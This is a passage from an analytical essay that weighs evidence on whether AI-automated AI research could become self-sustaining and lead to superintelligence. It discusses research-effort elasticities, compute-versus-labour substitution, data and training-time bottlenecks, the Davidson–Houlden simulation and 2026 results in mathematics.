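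The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one at the end of the 16 points. And it measures people's output, whereas research also depends on computing power for experiments. If human work has a weight of 55 per cent, as in Kwa's calculation in the previous section, a fourfold gain in that work multiplies total research effort by only 2.1, or about 5 per cent per point.

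### Testing the inputs

The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too, because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year, which covers only a model's initial training. They also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process. The table shows how the threshold moves when only one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
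|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and effort both triple each year (the original calculation) | 1.0 | 15% |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.8 | 18% |
| Efficiency grows sixfold a year | 1.6 | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 7% |
| Effort only doubles each year | 1.6 | 10% |
| Lowest central estimate by Ho and Whitfill | 1.2 | 13% |
| Highest central estimate by Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 8% |

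At the reported gain of 9 per cent a point, AI progress would already be self-sustaining if algorithms improved tenfold a year, and nearly self-sustaining if they improved sixfold. At the more realistic 5 per cent, it would fall short in every row. The conclusion that today's AI is below the threshold is therefore stronger than the gap between 9 and 15 suggests, at least as an average over the whole period.

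Research effort might also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI made up 10 per cent of a company's research spending and grew 100-fold in a year, the threshold would rise to about 20 per cent, though nobody outside the companies knows the true share.

The link between efficiency and the index is the best-measured of the three elasticities, but it depends on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more computing power. In a 2025 paper, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved more for large training runs than for small ones. If many of the gains appear only when companies also build bigger models, better algorithms on fixed hardware would add fewer than 4.5 points per doubling, and each point would have to contribute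 more. But companies may have invented algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips, and AI researchers with a fixed supply might look for different ones.

A separate calculation in the same paper also suggests that the threshold is hard to reach. Older evidence implies that one extra index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a model. The gain in total research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. Even if the percentage is 30, running AI would have to take up about half of all research spending to reach the threshold. If it is 15, the gain would fall just short even if running AI took up all research spending. But this evidence combines two studies of different tasks and dates from 2023, so it could be badly out of date.

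More efficient algorithms also allow a company to run more copies, which Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation leaves out. The extra copies could push progress over the threshold even if gains in capability alone were too small. So far the effect seems weak. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their costs with those of human contributors, whose work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of improvement. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars, so running more copies of them would have helped little. The result comes from a single run, and a better model might find ideas that these agents missed.

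### Why the average may hide a recent change

The 9 per cent figure is an average since February 2025, but whether progress is self-sustaining now depends on the latest improvements. If the first eight points had made researchers 1.25 times as productive and the next eight had made them 3.2 times as productive again, the total gain would still be fourfold, but each of the last eight points would have raised productivity by nearly 15 per cent.

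Later advances in AI probably do help researchers more than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In an Anthropic test of choosing the next step in a research project, Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time. An AI that can write code but not choose experiments leaves people with much of the work, so each new research ability it gains could be worth more than the last.

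Chan and colleagues also think the gains are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite an earlier version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so their view is not independent evidence.

### Whether METR's findings change the answer

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out about two months after Cunningham and colleagues' September paper. Its central estimate is that AI makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is strong evidence that AI now matters to the pace of research, but it doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. If AI made research twice as fast and every later model gave the same help, progress would continue at the new pace without speeding up again.

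Cotra guesses that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, which allows a check of METR's findings against the threshold. If researchers and computing power matter equally, as she supposes, AI makes total research effort a little over three times as high as it would otherwise be. Over 16 index points, that is an average increase of about 7 per cent a point, still below the threshold of 15 per cent. The average is lower if the unreleased models METR studied score higher than Opus 4.8, as they probably do.

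The most recent gains could be above the threshold. If AI's help for researchers rose from fourfold in April to tenfold in October, total effort rose about 1.6-fold. That would be enough if the models improved by no more than three points over those months. However, the fourfold figure comes from a staff survey and the tenfold figure from Cotra's calculation, so the difference may not be a real increase.

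The trend METR found is also less dramatic than self-sustaining acceleration would eventually be. Anthropic's newer models fit a steeper line than its older ones, but the line shows no clear sign of bending upwards. Even an upward bend would not show that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because Anthropic was adding staff and chips throughout, and self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without such additions. METR's findings make it more likely that Anthropic is near the threshold, but they do not show that it has crossed it.

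Better data could reduce this uncertainty considerably. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

### How long an acceleration could last

Passing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration, because the elasticities can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce a "growth spurt". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress might be very fast for a while, but efficiency could at most double. A process can also be close to its natural limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double that share.

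Ord considers what a longer acceleration might look like. He focuses on the "generation time", the time from one AI to the better AI it helps to build. Automation could shorten this time greatly, but probably not to zero.

He suggests that an explosion might therefore have several phases. At first, people set the pace and growth is exponential. As AI takes over, each loop gets shorter and growth accelerates. Once the loops cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Eventually it levels off as AI approaches some limit. Suppose each loop doubles AI's capability and automation shortens it from a year to a month. Capability would then double 12 times a year, growing about 4,000-fold annually, but the doublings would stop getting closer together.

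Growth that becomes infinite by a fixed date is much harder to achieve. If the loops took 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on, with each taking 12 months divided by its place in the sequence, they would keep getting shorter. But their total length would grow without limit, so capability could never become infinite by a fixed date, however much each loop added. If each loop instead took half as long as the last, as the doublings do in the earlier hyperbolic example, infinitely many would fit into 24 months. Very small differences in how quickly the loops shorten can therefore determine whether infinitely many fit into a limited time.

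Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an unlimited explosion. For example, if monthly growth went from 10 per cent to 20 to 30 and the pattern continued, capability would remain finite at every date, even though the early months might look like the start of a rise to infinity. An elasticity above 1 is evidence for an unlimited explosion and an elasticity below 1 is evidence against it, but the curve could change direction later. Existing measures of AI capability are also far too noisy to detect small differences near this threshold.

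For most practical purposes, how fast growth becomes and how far it goes matter more than whether it could be infinite. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into each year.

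## Whether computing power, data or human tasks would stop the acceleration

A company that automated its AI research might gain millions of researchers overnight, but it would have no more chips for testing their ideas. If experiments took up all the available computing power, extra researchers might add almost nothing, and progress could fail to accelerate even if *r* (the returns to research effort) were well above 1. Shortages of data, time or human attention could have the same effect.

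### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. AI researchers could substitute for computing power by thinking harder about which experiments to run. But researchers and computing power would be complements if every good idea eventually needed a large test.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. If *σ* is 2 and researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a company will use about 2 per cent more computing power per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If it is 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

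The table shows how much research a company would do if it added researchers but no chips, assuming both mattered equally at the start. The last column applies the conditions Whitfill and Wu derive for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

| *σ* | Research with 10 times the researchers | Research with 1,000 times the researchers | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | *r* above 1 |
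| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | *r* above 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | Research that gets easier as it advances |
| 0 | No change | No change | Research that gets easier as it advances |

An *r* above 2 is a hard condition to meet, since the central estimates Chan and colleagues rely on range from 1.2 to 1.9. The condition in the last two rows is even harder to meet. If research got easier fast enough to meet it, a fixed number of human researchers could already have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

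### Two answers from the same data

To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so they could see how far the companies shifted towards it.

Their first specification treats every unit of computing power as equally useful, whatever the size of the company's models. It gives a *σ* of 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a *σ* of −0.10. A negative *σ* is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra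 experiments.

The two conclusions are opposite because the price of a single calculation fell sharply while the price of a large experiment rose. The largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even compared with researchers' wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. If it was getting cheaper, they were probably using it in place of other things, but if it was getting more expensive, they probably couldn't do without it.

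The data are too weak to show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. In the second specification, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The one-third figure comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that final training runs took only 10 per cent of the computing power used for research and development, and experiments took the rest. The exact ratio matters only if it changed over time, and nobody has shown that it stayed constant.

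The first estimate is not very secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. They also point out that if the first specification were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

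The choice between the two specifications depends on whether useful experiments must get bigger as the largest models do. If researchers can learn what they need from small tests, a company with a fixed number of chips can keep finding better algorithms. Otherwise, the number of useful experiments it can run limits its progress.

Researchers can clearly learn something from small experiments. They already train a series of small models and use the results to predict how a much larger one will perform. If a test a thousandth the size of the largest model is good enough, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power it would need for one at full size. But a constant reduction in test size does not remove the limit, because the number of tests is still fixed. To escape the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests, so that a thousandth of the size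 was enough this year and a ten-thousandth the next.

Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly produce such improvements. The TasteVal experiment, in which Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power more efficiently than human experts, is some evidence for this. However, the experiment did not test whether the models' findings would still hold in a training run thousands of times larger.

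### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together, including the switch to the transformer, they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design called an LSTM. Multiplying the separate effects would give 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for untested improvements, the team could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

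They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating the curves to the computing power of 2023 gave an early transformer an advantage of 352 times. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed another 3.7 times. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times, still well short of 22,000. These two changes make up 88 per cent of that total when progress is counted in doublings.

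The figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest model trained for the study had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading models have many billions. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models. But its finding that some algorithms help large models far more than small ones does not depend on the exact figure.

That finding weakens the case for an explosion on fixed hardware in two ways. First, some apparent algorithmic progress comes from using more chips. Gundlach and colleagues consider a company that builds ever larger models with one modern design and discovers nothing new. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that measure they do not improve. Second, the most valuable ideas may look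 unimpressive in a small test, and some might even make a small model worse. AI researchers who could run only small tests might therefore discard an advance as important as the transformer.

### What this means without new chips

A simple formula in the appendix by Cunningham and colleagues shows how serious the problem could be. Forecasters usually assume that capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is the computing power used for training. Doubling either one doubles the result. The appendix considers an extreme alternative:

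capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here min(*A*, *T*) is whichever of the two is smaller, so better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. The table uses made-up units.

| *A* | *T* | Usual formula | Alternative formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

In the third row, AI has made the algorithms ten times better, but capability has not changed because there are too few chips to use them. In the fourth row, doubling the number of chips quadruples capability. If AI research worked like this, an automated company might build up a stock of algorithms it could not yet use, and its capability might then jump when its next data centre opened.

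Cunningham and colleagues do not think the real relationship is this extreme. An AI with a fixed supply of chips might also look for algorithms that suit small training runs, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent. This is a reasonable hope, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that they do, but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. The size of training runs changes much less over a few months than over a decade, so most of the measured improvement should come from new ideas. This is a good defence of the companies' internal figures if his guess is right, but it is a weaker defence of public estimates that cover many years of growth in computing power. Chan and colleagues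 acknowledge that this growth could make existing estimates of *r* too high.

### What has driven recent progress

The companies themselves have much better information about this. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

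These statements are compatible if most computing power goes into experiments, as the 2024 estimate for OpenAI suggests. A company might need relatively little computing power to train its best model but a great deal to find out how to train it. Kaplan's account is therefore evidence that progress doesn't require ever larger training runs, but it doesn't show that AI researchers could make the same progress with a fixed supply of chips for experiments.

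The recent acceleration at Anthropic does not show this either. METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. In Kwa's central estimate, AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, so research goes about 1.7 times as fast with the same chips. With 2.5 times the computing power as well, research would go 2.5 times as fast, and AI alone would account for a little under half of the gain. Tadepalli infers the increase in computing power from Anthropic's incentive to provide it. If the company did provide it, METR's finding is weaker evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

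A real company would not have to keep its number of chips fixed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a loop like the one in the GATE model, in which better AI pays for more chips, is already running inside individual companies. This loop could keep research accelerating even if software alone could not, but it depends on factories, power supplies and local consent. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

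### Running out of data

Language models get most of their knowledge from internet text, and the supply of new text is growing slowly. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 this supply will no longer support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for an AI that is more capable than they are.

The proposed solution to the data shortage is for AI to produce its own data, for example by practising on problems whose answers a program can check. Genewein and colleagues think AI agents could overcome the shortage relatively smoothly by learning from what they do in simulations and in the real world. AI research suits this method well because its results are often easy to check.

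Researchers disagree about how much progress has depended on data. Some cited by Cunningham and colleagues argue that most new algorithms let a model learn more from the same text, which would make a data shortage less of a problem. Others, like Patel, credit mostly better data, which AI might also learn to produce. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that better filtering of internet text gives only a one-time boost, but that AI could help design a growing supply of practice problems for later training.

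A shortage of data therefore seems unlikely to stop AI from getting better at AI research, as long as AI can easily test its own work. It could still hold AI back in fields such as biology.

### Training runs and work that must happen in order

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation of AI required a full training run, there could be only about four generations a year, however many researchers were available. Progress could still speed up if each generation improved by more than the last, but training time would limit how quickly discoveries fed back into research.

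Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to shorten it. A company can keep improving an existing model through further training and better tools, without starting again. It can also use more efficient algorithms to reach a given level of capability sooner. But if its algorithms become twice as efficient, it must choose between training an equally good model in half the time and training a better one in the same time. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

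Some research steps also have to be done in order. Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which takes a day of thought and then a day-long experiment, and each depends on the result of the one before. The project takes 20 days. Adding a million researchers would not shorten it, but researchers who think 30 times as fast could finish in a little over ten days. Almost all of that time is spent waiting for experiments, so the next gain has to come from running faster or fewer experiments.

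The worked example by Chan and colleagues, in which AI progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months, makes no allowance for this. It uses averages from three fields of AI research that put *λ*, the elasticity of new improvements to research effort, at 1.40. Doubling the number of researchers would then produce 2.6 times as much progress, although *λ* is usually 1 or less. The same averages imply an *r* of about 1.4. (The figure of 1.66 in the previous section would be correct only if *λ* were 1.) If *r* stays at 1.4, the time needed for a tenfold acceleration depends heavily on *λ*:

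| *λ* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 91% | 44 months |

In this model, acceleration still happens when research is hard to divide among many workers, but the explosion can take almost four years instead of a year and a half. That would leave much more time for some other limit to take effect.

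### Tasks only people can do

AI might also be unable to do some of the research, such as judging which questions are worth asking. If people still had to do 10 per cent of the work, research could go at most ten times as fast, as in Thorstad's example of a bottleneck. If they had to do only 1 per cent, the limit would be 100 times.

A human bottleneck therefore matters less if it keeps shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model of software and hardware research in which automation can in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks, if it advances quickly enough in both fields. Each doubling of the limit on acceleration requires AI to take over half of whatever people still do. This gets harder if the last tasks are the hardest, and nobody has good data on which tasks will be last.

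Some human work may remain because people want it to. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". If a company required people to understand and approve each major change, it could progress only as fast as they could review the changes, even if AI could do everything else. But this limit would last only as long as the company, its competitors and governments were willing to keep it.

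### Experiments that could settle the question

An AI company could test this most directly by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then comparing their progress. Whitfill and Wu say they plan such randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such a test would be expensive, and suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people, which would be cheaper and closer to what would happen in an intelligence explosion.

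The cheapest study they suggest is a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. If researchers and computing power matter equally, doubling only the researchers should multiply progress by about 1.47 when *σ* is 2.58, 1.41 when it is 1, and 1.33 when it is 0.5. Managers probably couldn't estimate progress precisely enough to tell these apart. They might notice if *σ* were close to 0, since doubling the researchers would then achieve almost nothing. Asking about ten times the researchers would make the values of *σ* much easier to distinguish, but few managers have seen their team grow tenfold while its computing power stayed the same.

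Cunningham and colleagues call for testing the same algorithms in training runs of several sizes, which would show how much of the algorithms' benefit remains without more chips. Only a few companies can afford to do this at the size of today's leading models. Similar tests could keep the algorithms fixed and change the training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not try.

Companies could also publish more of what they already know. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes regular reports on how companies allocate their computing power and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's figures. Several years of these figures from several companies could replace the one-third that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much computing power, data, human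 tasks and slow processes hold back their research.

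## Whether faster AI research would lead to general superintelligence

Faster AI research might not produce superintelligence even if it overcame every shortage of chips, data and time. An ASI has to outperform large organisations of people across a very broad range of tasks, but an AI needs only one kind of skill to keep improving its own algorithms. It could become extraordinarily good at improving algorithms and remain mediocre at running a laboratory or a business.

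### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues' model separates narrow capability, which is skill at improving AI algorithms, from broad capability, which is skill at the wide range of work that the economy values. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration therefore does not include broad capability, and AI research could keep speeding up even if broad capability barely improved.

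Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much each algorithmic improvement adds to it. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the first doubling adds 10 points on some scale of broad capability.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months taken | Points gained per month if every doubling adds 10 | Points gained per month if each adds half as many as the last |
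|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

In the last column, broad progress slows even though algorithms are improving faster than ever. It would hold steady if the gain from each doubling shrank by exactly a quarter, which would cancel the effect of the shorter doubling time.

The gains might be smaller in fields where data is scarce or feedback is slow. An AI can test many times a day whether a new algorithm trains a small model faster. But an AI learning to manage people may have few records of how good managers settle disputes, and it might wait years to learn whether a decision was right.

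Cunningham and colleagues find no sign of shrinking gains in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen steadily with computing power over many orders of magnitude. But the index combines benchmarks, and most benchmarks have easily graded answers, so it is a poor measure of the skills most likely to lag.

They also call their clean split a strong simplification, because a real narrow acceleration would probably extend to mathematics, games, software and perhaps computational chemistry. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than one in broad capabilities, but give no probability for either.

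### Growth spurts

Narrow progress can also speed up and then stop, when the part of model training that AI improves fastest cannot be improved much further. For example, kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, can at most double in speed if they already run at 50 per cent efficiency.

Suppose the kernels start at 50 per cent efficiency and AI removes half of the remaining waste in each round of work. Efficiency rises to 75 per cent, then 87.5, then about 94. The first round makes the kernels 50 per cent faster, but the second adds only 17 per cent and the third 7 per cent, so someone who saw only the first round might mistake it for the start of an explosion. Even removing all the waste would only double the kernels' speed, which equals less than four months of ordinary progress if effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

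Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go, so a series of spurts could add up to a long acceleration. That would require AI to keep finding new parts of the process to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with a model's basic design, where tests are expensive. This is an obstacle because the switch to the transformer, a change in basic design, accounts for much of the measured gain in efficiency at large scale.

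### How large and how fast

The most detailed attempt to estimate the size of a software-only acceleration is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Their simulation begins when an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company never adds chips and never pauses for people to check that the work is safe. Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times, each time drawing four inputs at random from the ranges below.

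| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the speed of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling on software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the speed of progress from twice as many researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the third row, each year of progress means a tenfold gain in efficiency, so the ceiling is between 10^6 and 10^16 times the starting efficiency. As software approaches the ceiling, *r* falls steadily towards zero. In the median case, *r* drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there, and progress slows from then on.

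For comparison, the last column shows what the same range of initial jumps would imply if the pace never changed afterwards and there were no ceiling.

| Progress at the recent pace | Time it takes | Probability in the simulation | Probability if the pace never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | A year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | A year or less | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | Four months or less | 41% | 21% |
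| At least 10 years | Four months or less | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same with or without AI improving itself. They come mostly from the assumed jump when millions of hours of extra labour arrive, because the cases in which progress then speeds up roughly cancel out those in which it slows down. So the main finding, a roughly 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, is weak evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration, and could be right even if *r* were a little below 1. The feedback loop matters much more for short bursts.

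### How much rests on judgement

Davidson and Houlden say that guesswork significantly influences their results, as their estimate of *r* shows. They started with 1.4, an estimate from computer vision. They doubled it because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after initial training. Then they cut it to 3 because a company with fixed hardware could run fewer experiments, to 1.7 because it could not discover algorithms suited to larger machines, and to 1.2 because the easiest improvements would already be gone. The final figure is close to the first only because the large increases and cuts nearly cancel out.

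The estimate of how efficient AI could eventually become is even more speculative. They suppose that training the first automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations, and that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. AI could then become 10,000 times as efficient just by matching people. To estimate the gains beyond that, they list ways to improve on human learning, such as better teaching material and learning rules that a brain cannot physically carry out, and guess a factor for each. Multiplying the guesses gives between 4 and 14 further tenfold gains. They thought 14 seemed extremely high, so they used 10.

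These figures are far beyond anything on record. Even the disputed estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 is well short of the lowest ceiling, a millionfold. If the true ceiling were a hundredfold, progress would stop after the equivalent of two years.

When the simulation has automation arrive gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year is 32 per cent instead of 18. Davidson and Houlden think the chance is higher because they gave this version more optimistic inputs. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

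Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, roughly estimates that six years of progress would turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million that think four times as fast. Each would surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses an ordinary one. That could well be enough for superhuman AI research, but the simulation cannot show whether such an explosion would reach ASI. It represents ability as a single number, which measures how good AI is at AI research, and assumes that other skills keep pace.

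### Mathematics as a test

AI's results in mathematics in 2026 show how far AI can advance in one field when a computer can check the answers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes six months of progress that began in May, when an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that AI might help to prove it in 2050.

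Forecasters had also been too cautious. Superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that another of the Millennium problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. If AI research is similar to mathematics, its progress could be just as abrupt.

The Riemann proof also shows how uneven the same system can be within one subject. A computer could check all 17 million lines, but Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Levent Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The AI had very good feedback on whether each step was valid but very little on whether anyone could follow the argument. Explaining a proof of that length would be hard for anyone, so this case is only suggestive.

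People also still helped choose where to look, which was the hardest part of the work to check. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Toby Ord, quoted in Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics.

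Patel replies that AI companies don't need it to. Mathematicians want understanding, and value a proof partly for the theory it leads to. AI companies mainly want to know which training method works better, so an AI that tested thousands of small ideas would be far more valuable to them than to mathematicians. This is a good argument that narrow skill could drive AI research a long way, but it does not show that the resulting AI would be good at anything else.

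### Work that is hard to check

Skills do carry over from one checkable task to another. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks. Its scores rose by 5 to 20 percentage points on six tests it had not been trained on. One of these tests consists of software projects that take several hours, and the training included no tasks of that length.

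Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether training an AI on tasks with checkable answers also improves its work on tasks with no definite answer. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of feedback. Some copies solved mathematics problems and learned from a program that checked the answers. Others held open-ended conversations and learned from a "reward model", an AI trained to predict which replies people prefer.

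| Training | Mathematics test | Programming test | Conversation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, with a program checking answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Mathematics training improved the model's programming as much as conversation training did. It also made the model considerably better at conversation, but by less than half as much as feedback based on human preferences did. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did not close the gap, scoring 30.3 on the conversation test.

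This is close to what the narrow view predicts, because some improvement carries over to other tasks but then stops without the right feedback. However, the result comes from small models, and chatting well is very different from managing a company. The last row also gives some support to the view that intelligence is general, since a model trained without an answer key became almost as good at mathematics as one trained with it.

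Research judgement is a more direct test. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six leading models seven new papers on language AI and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments and rank them by how worthwhile they were. Other AI agents tried to run all 415 experiments. Two AI judges searched for similar earlier work, and three AI auditors assessed each experiment's soundness and value. By these standards, 194 were sound, valuable and new. But Kanke found no evidence that a model's top-ranked experiment was better than the one it had written down first. Only about 5 per cent of the experiments opened a new direction. For one of the papers, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or in teams.

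In TasteVal, AI chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, but the models had a fixed goal and a score to aim for. Kanke's models had to decide what was worth finding out. Together, the results suggest that AI's research judgement is much stronger once somebody has defined success.

Kanke's study had no human researchers for comparison, and its reliance on AI auditors is a serious weakness. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites tests in which AI judges of research were right less than 55 per cent of the time and were worst at verifying evidence. Unreliable judges are also a problem for AI companies, because AI grading is the obvious way to get feedback on tasks that no program can check. In tests that ask agents to rediscover the findings of a published paper hidden from them, the best agents passed between a few per cent and about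 20 per cent of the time, and they often departed from the proper experimental procedure.

The evidence is thinner in laboratory science. Genewein and colleagues list eight recent achievements by AI, and seven of them are proofs, programs or designs that people or computers can check without a laboratory. The exception is a system whose agents compete to suggest new uses for existing drugs, and only experiments can show which suggestions are right. According to *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026), agents in biology are likely to work mainly with observational data in the near term. Even POPPER, a system built to try to disprove hypotheses, analyses existing data rather than running physical experiments.

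On management, Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or budgets. The companies might be holding back out of caution, so this is only weak evidence that AI would manage research badly. Overall, the evidence from 2026 fits a narrow acceleration better than a broad one, but most of it concerns what AI can do now rather than what faster research might change.

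### Discovering a general way to learn

The best counterargument is that narrow research could produce a general result. Patel accepts that GPT-6 is narrow, saying it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as his video editor. Yet it is much better than GPT-3 at almost everything, and he expects automated AI research to produce as much progress in a single year as separates those two models. Reasoning models are a good precedent, because researchers first developed them on school mathematics and simple programming and later found them useful in many other fields.

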